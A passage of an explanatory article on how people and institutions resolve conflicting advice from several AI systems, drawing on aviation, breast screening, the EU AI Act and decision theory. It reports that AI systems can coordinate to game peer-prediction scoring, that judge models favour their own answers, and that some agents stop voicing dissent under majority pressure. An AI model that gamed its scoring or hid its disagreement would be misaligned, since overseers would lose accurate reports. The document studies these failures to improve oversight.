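Outside interests can also outweigh the payment. If each percentage point that the manufacturer adds to its stated probability earns it another 4 cents in expected sales, it profits most by overstating the probability by 20 points, for example by stating 90% when it believes 70%. The hospital would have to raise the $10 in the formula to $40 to reduce the exaggeration to 5 points. The hospital also learns the outcome only if it uses the treatment, so it may never be able to score a warning that it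 follows.

Peer prediction rewards an adviser according to how its reports compare with another adviser's, so it can be used for questions whose answers never become known. Rewarding simple agreement would fail because both advisers could always say yes. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a better rule, which takes the rate at which two advisers' answers match on the same question and subtracts the rate at which they match on different questions. Two independent systems that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. If the right answer is yes half the time, one system's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question 50% of the time. Their score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while two systems that always say yes score 1 − 1 = 0.

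The rule's weakness is that systems can score well by coordinating on something other than the truth. If both systems say yes whenever the medicine's name has an even number of letters, and half the names do, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones. They therefore score 0.50, far more than honest systems, even though their answers are worthless. Two copies of one model would also score 0.50 without any intention to cheat, so the rule gives the highest scores to second opinions that add no information.

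Checking some answers against the truth can restore the incentive to be honest. If the hospital pays $1 per point of this score, the two coordinated systems each gain 32 cents per question over honest ones. Suppose a pharmacist checks one question in ten, and on those questions the hospital pays for correct answers instead of the score. Honest systems are right on 80% of them and coordinated ones on 50%, so the hospital would have to pay more than $9.60 per correct answer to make honesty more profitable. At that price, it might as well drop the comparison between systems and pay only for the checked answers.

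## How do products and institutions settle conflicts between AI systems?

So far the patient has had to collect and compare her assistants' answers herself. Several companies now sell products that do this for her, usually by having another model summarize the answers. Airlines, hospitals and governments have dealt with conflicting advice for much longer, and tend to settle it with a rule about who has the final say.

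### Products that ask several models

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released Model Council in February 2026. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the user picks three models and asks one question, which each model answers independently. Another model then makes a table showing where the answers agree, where they differ and which points appear in only one. The user can also open each full answer. CIOL, a technology news site, adds that this other model also resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer.

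*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post (gauravanand, 2026), describes two ways that Researcher, the company's tool for writing long reports, uses multiple models. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a third model summarizes how the two compare. Microsoft's instructions say the user can then pick one report or combine them. In Critique, the default, one model writes a draft and another reviews and improves it. The user gets the improved report, so any disagreement between the two models is settled without the user seeing it.

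VentureBeat describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which models answer a question, review each other's answers without seeing which model wrote them, and pass everything to a "chairman" model that writes the final answer. The mobile app OneAnswerAI reduces errors by accepting only information that the models agree on, according to a promotional article by Foroudian, *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*. If only one of the patient's three assistants mentioned her kidneys, a strict version of that rule would remove the warning.

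### What a summary leaves out

Microsoft's post gives benchmark scores for Critique but none for Council. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design of their own in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without web access. Grok 4.6 organized the three answers into notes, and a separate run of Grok 4.6 wrote the final answer from the question and the notes. A DeepSeek model scored every answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain.

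| Answer | Average score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Council | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.7 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |

The council was no better than its best member, Claude. It beat Claude on 49 questions, lost on 49 and tied on two, while generating almost three times as much text. It would still help a user who doesn't know which of the three models is best, much as a majority vote does. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports a similar benefit on eye cases. Councils of the strongest models scored 4.25 points above those models' average of 90.8%. Councils of weaker models gained more, between 7.75 and 9.5 points.

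Wu and colleagues also counted which of the desired points survived into the council's answer.

| Models that made the point | Number of points | Kept by the council |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% |

Points that only one model made were 16% of the total but 68% of the losses. Scoring errors may explain some of this, because a point the judge wrongly credited to one model would probably also be marked as missing from the final answer. But the loss is hard to dismiss, since Grok's instructions stated that agreement alone doesn't make a claim true. Writing the answer directly from the three originals, without the notes, kept even fewer of these points (43.7%). *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports a larger loss in its own test, where blending the answers lost roughly three in four of the good ideas that only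 one model had offered.

Some omissions are deliberate. One of Wu and colleagues' questions was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. According to the notes, no insurer could be named as the best because nobody had compared the wording of the policies, so the final answer gave only conditional advice. It scored 1 out of 4 for ranking the insurers and 1 for saying whether the budget was enough, and its total was slightly below those of all three originals. A cautious user might have preferred it. Wu and colleagues could trace the decision through the notes they had saved, which a user who sees only the final answer would not have.

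The choice of summarizer matters too, because a model may favour answers like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, they placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than other models did. The difference wasn't explained by the quality of the answers or by being told which model wrote them, so hiding the names, as Karpathy's program does, may not be enough. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, while 9 marked them down and 3 showed no notable bias either way.

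A product can reduce this risk by using a summarizer from outside the panel, as Wu and colleagues did. In Karpathy's default setup, the chairman and one of the panel's members are both Gemini models. Microsoft's scores for Critique raise the same concern, because Critique uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic and the judge was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model.

Developers can also require a summarizer to justify its choices. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for research on machine-learning theory, three models write separate drafts and criticize each other's. The model that combines the drafts must address each disagreement and explain why it chose one side. The patient can likewise tell a summarizer to list every warning that only one assistant gave, with the reason for keeping or rejecting it. She can then check the list against the original answers.

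### Fixed precedence: the Überlingen collision

An institution can decide in advance which adviser to follow. Aviation regulators made their rule explicit after two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board.

A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the order to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding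 them down. Both aircraft descended, and they collided about half a minute later.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing gets no order from the controller and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | They move apart | They move apart |
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | They collide | The Tupolev probably passes below |

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had relied on the same source, but each relied on a different one. All crews therefore needed the same rule about which source took precedence, but Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules and the manuals based on them were incomplete and partly contradictory. A near miss over Japan in January 2001, in which a crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, had already shown the danger.

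In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

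TCAS has precedence because it measures the other aircraft's position about once a second and gives both crews matching orders, while a controller works from a slower radar picture and has to speak to one crew at a time. Crews must also obey unnecessary alarms, since they have no time to find out which alarms are real. The rule makes pilots responsible only for flying the manoeuvre and recognizing when it would be dangerous, but other people are still responsible for the rest of the system. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich control centre, of negligent homicide. Spanish courts later ordered the makers of TCAS to compensate some of the victims' families.

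Few AI advisers have earned that kind of precedence. In the medical panels that Zhu and colleagues audited, a "specialist" was the same model as the rest. The summaries gave more weight to a role or writing style than to the evidence in 35% of checks at the first summary and 69% by the third. Later rounds involved harder cases, which probably explains part of the rise. A pharmacy would have better reason to let an interaction database maintained by pharmacists override its AI assistants, provided it had compared their track records first.

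### Arbitration: breast screening

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have more time than pilots, and none is reliable enough to overrule the others automatically. In several European programmes, two radiologists therefore read every mammogram separately. If only one wants to recall the woman for further tests, a third radiologist or a panel decides, usually after reviewing the images and both opinions.

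This is expensive because most women have no cancer, but each still needs two readings. Researchers have been testing whether AI can take over some of the work. The two largest studies used it in different ways.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system rated the risk of each mammogram in one group. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, all with the AI's marks on screen. The comparison group got the usual two readings without AI. In PRAIM, a German study of about 460,000 women, two radiologists read every mammogram and could choose to use AI. The software labelled some mammograms as normal, and showed an alert if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal that the software had rated highly suspicious.

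| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, with AI | 6.4 | 2.1% |
| MASAI, without AI | 5.0 | 1.9% |
| PRAIM, with AI | 6.7 | 3.7% |
| PRAIM, without AI | 5.7 | 3.8% |

MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM because it assigned women to the two groups at random, while PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use the software. MASAI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. A low number of cancers appearing between screenings is a better sign of a good programme than a high number found at screening, since some of those found would never have caused harm. MASAI recorded 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that reducing the number of readings did no harm.

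PRAIM's alerts come closest to the patient's situation, because a radiologist and an AI system had reached opposite conclusions about the same images. The radiologist had to look again but could keep the original verdict, and the AI could not recall anyone itself. The alerts led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) found cancer.

Arbitrators may not weigh human and AI opinions equally. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms, and radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged and decided whether to recall the woman. They recalled a smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI than of those flagged only by one radiologist. But among the women they recalled, cancer was more common in the group flagged only by the AI. The radiologists may have been too sceptical of the AI, or they may have recalled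 only its most convincing cases. Hiding who flagged each case until the arbitrators have looked at the images would help distinguish these explanations.

Arbitration requires at least two opinions, and some proposals to save work would remove one of them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway's programme. The study's researchers propose sending radiologists only the scans that an AI system rates high-risk. This could cut human reading by about 70% and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. Having one radiologist read each scan instead of two would cut reading by only 50%, so a 70% cut means that many women's scans would get no human reading. If the AI missed a cancer on one of those scans, no radiologist could disagree with it, so the case would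 never reach an arbitrator. The study was retrospective, so it can't show how radiologists would behave under such a system.

When arbitration goes wrong, the radiologists and the programme that employs them are usually accountable for the decision. Separate records of each reading show whether both readers missed a cancer or the arbitrators overruled a reader who saw it.

### Division of responsibility: several imaging tools in one hospital

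Hospitals often buy AI tools that each do one job, but these tools can still conflict. Imaging Technology News's *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest scan that one tool has already marked. A second tool puts a risk score in its own list of cases, and a third requires a separate login. Each tool defines "urgent" differently, and the results arrive at different times.

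Suppose one tool marks a scan as urgent if a lump in the lung has more than a 10% chance of being cancer, and another does if it detects a blood clot. Both labels may be right by their own definitions, but the clot may need treatment within the hour, while the lump may need an appointment within two weeks. A list sorted only by "urgent" would give both patients the same priority.

The hospital can avoid this by assigning each finding to one tool and translating each tool's labels into deadlines, such as "call the ward now" or "review today". No two tools then answer the same question, and the radiologist decides what to do about the patient as a whole. If two tools both assess lung lumps, the hospital has to choose one or have someone settle their disagreements.

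False alarms also add up across tools. If each of three tools wrongly marks 5% of harmless scans as urgent, independently of the others, about 14% of harmless scans will get at least one urgent label (1 − 0.95³). A hospital that tests each tool separately could approve all three and still overload its staff.

At present, much of the work falls on the radiologist, who has to combine results from AI tools that the hospital bought separately. Imaging Technology News reports that the United States has cleared more than 1,500 AI algorithms, most of them for medical imaging. The article relies largely on Lior Eshel, whose company sells a platform that combines such tools, so his account of the problem also advertises his product. A platform would need testing too, because if it filters out results it rates as less relevant, it can omit a warning that only one tool raised, just as a written summary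 can.

The radiologist who signs the report is normally responsible for its contents, but she didn't choose the thresholds or decide where alerts appear. If an alert went to a list that nobody had told her to check, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility.

### Double confirmation: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some serious decisions, a law requires more than one person to agree. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, policing and medicine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognize their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

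A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also lift it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a wrong match can do great harm, if the requirement would be disproportionate.

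Under this rule, if one person confirms the match and the other doesn't, the organization may not act on it. Suppose each checker confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. But a face-recognition system selects people who look alike, so a resemblance that fools one checker will often fool the other, and the true figure could be much closer to 10%. The rule also adds work and causes the organization to miss some correct matches. If each checker independently rejects 5% of correct matches, the organization loses nearly 10% of them.

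For the two-person rule to add more than a second signature, the checkers should record their verdicts before they talk to each other, and preferably compare the images without seeing the system's confidence score. A second face-recognition program can't replace either checker, because the law requires two people.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that took effect in July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to biometric identification, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including many medical devices.

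The company that makes a system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organization that uses it must assign competent people to do so and give them the authority to intervene. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, Article 14 applies to each system separately and has no rule for cases where a hospital's two systems recommend opposite things.

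### Keeping a record of dissent

All four arrangements are easier to examine afterwards if someone keeps the rejected recommendations. Investigators of the Überlingen collision could reconstruct the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit because a recorder had stored it. A hospital that saves only its systems' final recommendation would have no such record of their disagreement.

The record should include each system's answer from before any discussion, because later statements can hide disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied language-model agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, a method for reading internal activity could still detect the premise that some of these agents had stopped stating. This suggests that a unanimous final vote can overstate how far the systems agree, though it doesn't mean that the agents that gave in had been right or that they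 held a belief as a person would.

For each disputed case, an institution could store:

- the question and the facts that each system received
- each system's name, version and first answer
- the final decision, who made it and when
- the reason for rejecting the other answer

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organizations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match. Six months may be too short in medicine, where a missed cancer can take years to appear. The logs won't contain a person's reasons for a decision unless the institution asks for them.

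### Overriding one system and following another

Suppose a pharmacist consults two AI systems. One warns against giving a patient two medicines together, and the other approves the combination. The pharmacist follows the approval, and the patient is harmed.

Details differ between countries, but courts generally ask whether a professional acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have done. In England, a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, and since 1997 that opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny. Under a test like this, neither the approval nor the warning settles whether the pharmacist is at fault. He would have to explain why he trusted one over the other.

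A good explanation might be that the system that approved the medicines had the patient's latest kidney result, while the other had an old one. "The other system usually gives too many warnings" is a weaker explanation unless he has figures to support it and checked this warning anyway. He would also need a reason for following the warning, since withholding a medicine can harm the patient too. A pilot who obeys TCAS is better protected because he is following a specific rule about which source to obey. An institution can give its staff similar protection with a written rule, but only if the rule is sensible and allows exceptions.

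The warning may count against the pharmacist in practice even if his decision was reasonable. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors in the United States to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had found the abnormality than if no AI had been used. Telling jurors how often the system made mistakes weakened the effect. A pharmacist's notes should therefore include the warning system's false alarm rate, if he knows it.

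The maker of a system can be liable as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A contradiction between two systems could help the patient's lawyer decide what to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that either system was defective, since even a well-made system makes some mistakes.

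These rules could discourage hospitals from asking for second opinions, because every stored warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. A hospital with only one system has fewer recorded disagreements to explain, although its patients may be less safe. Regulators and insurers could counter this by treating an override with documented reasons as a sign of careful practice, and by asking hospitals that use a single system how they would notice its mistakes.

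## What should be done when the disagreement cannot be settled?

Sometimes none of the checks settles the conflict. Suppose the leaflet doesn't cover the patient's combination and her assistants still give two yeses and a no. She can't find out tonight whether the medicines are safe together, but she has to decide whether to take them. The best choice depends on both how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

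### Expected losses

The patient can take both medicines, refuse the second one, or ask a pharmacist, who in this example always gives the right answer. The table lists an illustrative loss for each result. The loss of 5 for asking covers the trip and the wait.

| | Loss if the combination is safe | Loss if it is unsafe | Expected loss at a 70% chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | 0 | 100 | 30 |
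| Refuse the second | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ask the pharmacist | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The expected loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities. If three independent assistants are each right 70% of the time and split 2–1, the majority answer has a 70% chance of being right. At that probability, she should ask a pharmacist. If she can't reach one, she should refuse the second medicine, even though most of the assistants' answers were yes.

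If p is the probability that the combination is safe, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) for taking both and 10 × p for refusing. Asking is better than taking both when p is below 95%, and better than refusing when p is above 50%. If three independent assistants all say yes, p rises only to 92.7%, so she should still ask. A fourth yes would raise it to 96.7%, but only if the assistants' errors were independent.

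Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the risks and benefits of testing and treatment. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the higher one, and orders the test only if it is in between.

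### What further information is worth

The value of information is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. At 70%, the patient's best choice without a pharmacist has an expected loss of 7. A certain answer would reduce that to 0, so it is worth 7, and she can reasonably accept a loss of 5 to get it. With these losses, a certain answer is worth at most about 9.1, its value when p is 91% and taking and refusing have the same expected loss. If the only expert available were in a distant emergency department and the trip meant a loss of 12, she should decide without one.

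Information has no value if it can't change what she does. Suppose she consults a fourth independent assistant that is right 70% of the time. A yes would raise the probability of safety to 84%, and a no would lower it to 50%. If she can't ask a pharmacist, she should refuse after either answer. If she can, asking is at least as good as any other choice after either answer. The fourth assistant's answer is therefore useless to her, even though it would considerably change her belief.

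The same principle applies to choosing which questions to pass to people. *When Should Humans Step In* (2026) tested a rule for requesting human input wherever the AI and the person were expected to disagree most. Rules that also took into account how much each point mattered to the outcome did consistently better.

Real pharmacists make mistakes too. If hers is wrong in a fraction e of cases, whichever answer is true, then at a 70% chance of safety the expected loss from asking is 5 + 37 × e. Asking is better than refusing only if e is below about 5%.

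### When a system should defer to a person

An AI system that acts for someone also has to decide when to ask. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, the rule is to escalate when the system's chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

With losses of 5 and 100, the threshold is 95%, the same as the patient's threshold for taking both medicines. The formula has no lower threshold because it leaves out the option of refusing.

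DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, and the model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating. The accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time, its implicit threshold, was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would usually escalate even if it was certain to be right. The prompts didn't state how harmful a wrong decision or an unnecessary escalation would be, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally change how often its system asks for help.

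Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy. A system that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points acts when its real chance of being right is 85%. Acting then has an expected loss of 15, three times the loss from asking.

Instructions helped somewhat. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time at first, and 87% when it reasoned for longer and was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating. Training a small model to weigh the consequences step by step raised its score to 100%, but the prompt still included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, which the patient's assistants don't have for her question, the model scored about 84%.

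### Reviewing only the cases on which systems disagree

An institution with thousands of cases can let AI systems decide the ones they agree on and have people decide the rest. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) describes a trial of this approach for a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question. GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all now old models, sorted 2,499 abstracts into relevant and irrelevant.

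All three models agreed on 2,049 abstracts (82%). Their shared answer differed from the human decision on 46 of these (2.2%). In 44 of the 46, the models kept an abstract that the person had rejected, which adds work but loses no relevant abstracts. They discarded only two of the 237 abstracts that people considered relevant. A single reviewer made most of the human decisions, so some of the 46 may be that reviewer's mistakes.

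Across six datasets, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of abstracts. Hilkenmeier and colleagues recommend testing the models on a sample first and stopping if two overall scores are too low. That rule would have rejected the worst dataset, where the answers the models agreed on were right only 81% of the time. But it would have accepted two others in which the models discarded 12% and 15% of the relevant abstracts they agreed on (the 15% comes from a set of only 106). A team that needs to avoid missing studies should set a separate limit for that kind of error.

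Requiring more agreement makes the automatic decisions more accurate but leaves more work for people. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) measured this tradeoff with small open models that judged whether each of 1,020 medical trials had tested a drug.

| Models that had to agree | Abstracts decided automatically | Automatic decisions that were right |
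|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 86.6% | 97.8% |

Requiring four of five models to agree was almost as accurate as requiring three out of three, and it left about half as many abstracts for people to review. These figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because Courvoisier and colleagues rechecked the human answers only where at least four models had contradicted them. Mistakes that people and models shared therefore stayed in the answer key.

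Reviewing only the disagreements can't catch errors that all the systems share. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked roughly 1,000 short answers. They disagreed on 155 and agreed on the wrong mark for another 89, which such a review would have missed.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with two conventional classifiers that rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. Both classifiers agreed in 57% of the cases that the combined system got wrong, and in 91% of the cases where it rated a threat too low. The 91% is partly due to the design, because the system used the more severe rating whenever the classifiers disagreed. More worryingly, making one classifier more accurate reduced disagreement from 15.3% to 13.8% of cases, and a larger share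 of the remaining errors went unflagged.

People should also check a random sample of the cases where the systems agree. If they check 150 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the agreed answers are wrong.

Reviewers don't always settle the cases they receive. For *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three analysts judged 161 accounting items on which language models had disagreed. They were unanimous on 81, split 2–1 on 75 and gave three different answers on five. Two senior specialists resolved three of those five and left the other two open.

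### The cost of escalating too often

Every request for a decision takes some of the reviewer's attention, so asking more often can make review less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the actions its programming assistant asks permission for. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

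Reviewers can catch fewer errors when they check more cases, because they tire. Suppose a pharmacist catches 90% of the errors when she checks the 20 most doubtful cases each day, but only 60% when she checks 100. If the 20 cases contain 12 errors and the 100 contain 16, she catches about 11 errors in the shorter list and fewer than 10 in the longer one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model of tiring reviewers, although it didn't test the model on people.

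Hospitals have long had this problem with automatic medication alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. One remedy is to rank the alerts. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders 1%. Mandatory alerts may leave doctors little choice, so these figures don't prove that doctors read them more carefully. But fewer than 3% of all alerts were mandatory, so doctors could practically take each one seriously.

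A manager can watch for tired reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as many as before. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks.

### When the probabilities are not credible

All of these calculations need a probability, and the patient may not trust hers because she doesn't know how accurate her assistants are or how many errors they share. But asking the pharmacist is best at any probability between 50% and 95%, so she only has to decide whether the true figure could plausibly lie outside that range.

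She can also look for an action that is acceptable under every answer. If one assistant says to take the medicines two hours apart and another says four, leaving four hours satisfies both, as long as neither sets a maximum gap. If they disagree about a painkiller but all approve of a different one, she can use that.

She could also choose a step she can reverse. Since she can't undo a dose she has swallowed, she may be able to wait until the pharmacy opens before taking the second medicine. Waiting has its own risks if the medicine treats a serious infection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists flagging irreversible actions as one way for people to supervise AI agents.

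If no such option exists, one can use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the patient, the largest regrets are 100 for taking both medicines, 10 for refusing and 5 for asking, so she should ask.

The rule has a well-known weakness. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a farmer will have a dry or wet season, and she has no reason to trust one more than the other. The table shows her losses in thousands of dollars.

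| Crop | Loss if dry | Loss if wet | Largest regret without rice as an option | Largest regret with rice as an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Maize | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rice | 9 | 1 | – | 7 |

If she considers only wheat and maize, the rule picks wheat. If another system suggests rice, the rule picks maize, although nothing about wheat or maize has changed and she won't plant rice. A bad suggestion from one more AI assistant could therefore reverse a choice between two better options. She can reduce this risk if, before calculating the regrets, she drops options she would never seriously consider. The rule also doesn't use evidence about which season is more likely, so it makes sense only when she has almost no such evidence.

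### When the conflict is about values

The losses in these examples are value judgments, and they can change the decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose two patients both put the chance that two medicines are safe together at 70%, and neither can reach a pharmacist. If the combination is safe, refusing it means a loss of 10 for one patient and 50 for the other, because nothing else controls her pain. The first should refuse, but the second should take both medicines, since her expected loss is 30 if she takes them and 35 if she refuses. An assistant that answers only yes or no has to rely on some such figure without showing it.

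Accuracy scores cannot settle this kind of conflict, because no later outcome will show how much pain relief is worth a given risk. The choice belongs to the patient, who lives with the result. Decisions that mainly affect other people, such as who gets the last intensive care bed, belong to a body with the authority to make them and a duty to explain them. Leaving these decisions to a model could impose the same priorities on every hospital that uses it, since most of the models given Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas hardly varied their choices.

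An authorised body can write down its priorities and have AI systems apply them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that when models classified conversations, detailed written standards cut disagreement between them by a factor of up to 57. Most of the remaining disagreements came from cases where several provisions applied and the standard didn't say how to interpret the user's intent. People could settle many of these cases at once by clarifying the standard. A standard can produce consistent answers and still be unfair, so the people it affects need a way to challenge it.

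It is less clear whether an assistant should lay out the options or recommend one. Laying them out shows the user what she would give up with each and lets her apply her own priorities instead of the developer's. People may also engage more with a choice when they can see all of it. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions, although a plan also contains more to object to.

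Someone who is ill or busy may not want to compare five treatments, and asking them to weigh every minor choice would tire them, just as constant alerts would. A list of options also isn't neutral, because whoever writes it chooses the options and their order.

An assistant can often avoid this dilemma with a conditional recommendation, such as "Take the stronger painkiller if you most want to sleep through the night, and the weaker one if you have to drive in the morning." This is nearly as short as a single recommendation but leaves the value judgment to the patient. If she has already said she has to drive, the assistant can recommend the weaker one and give the driving as its reason, so she can correct the assistant if her plans change.
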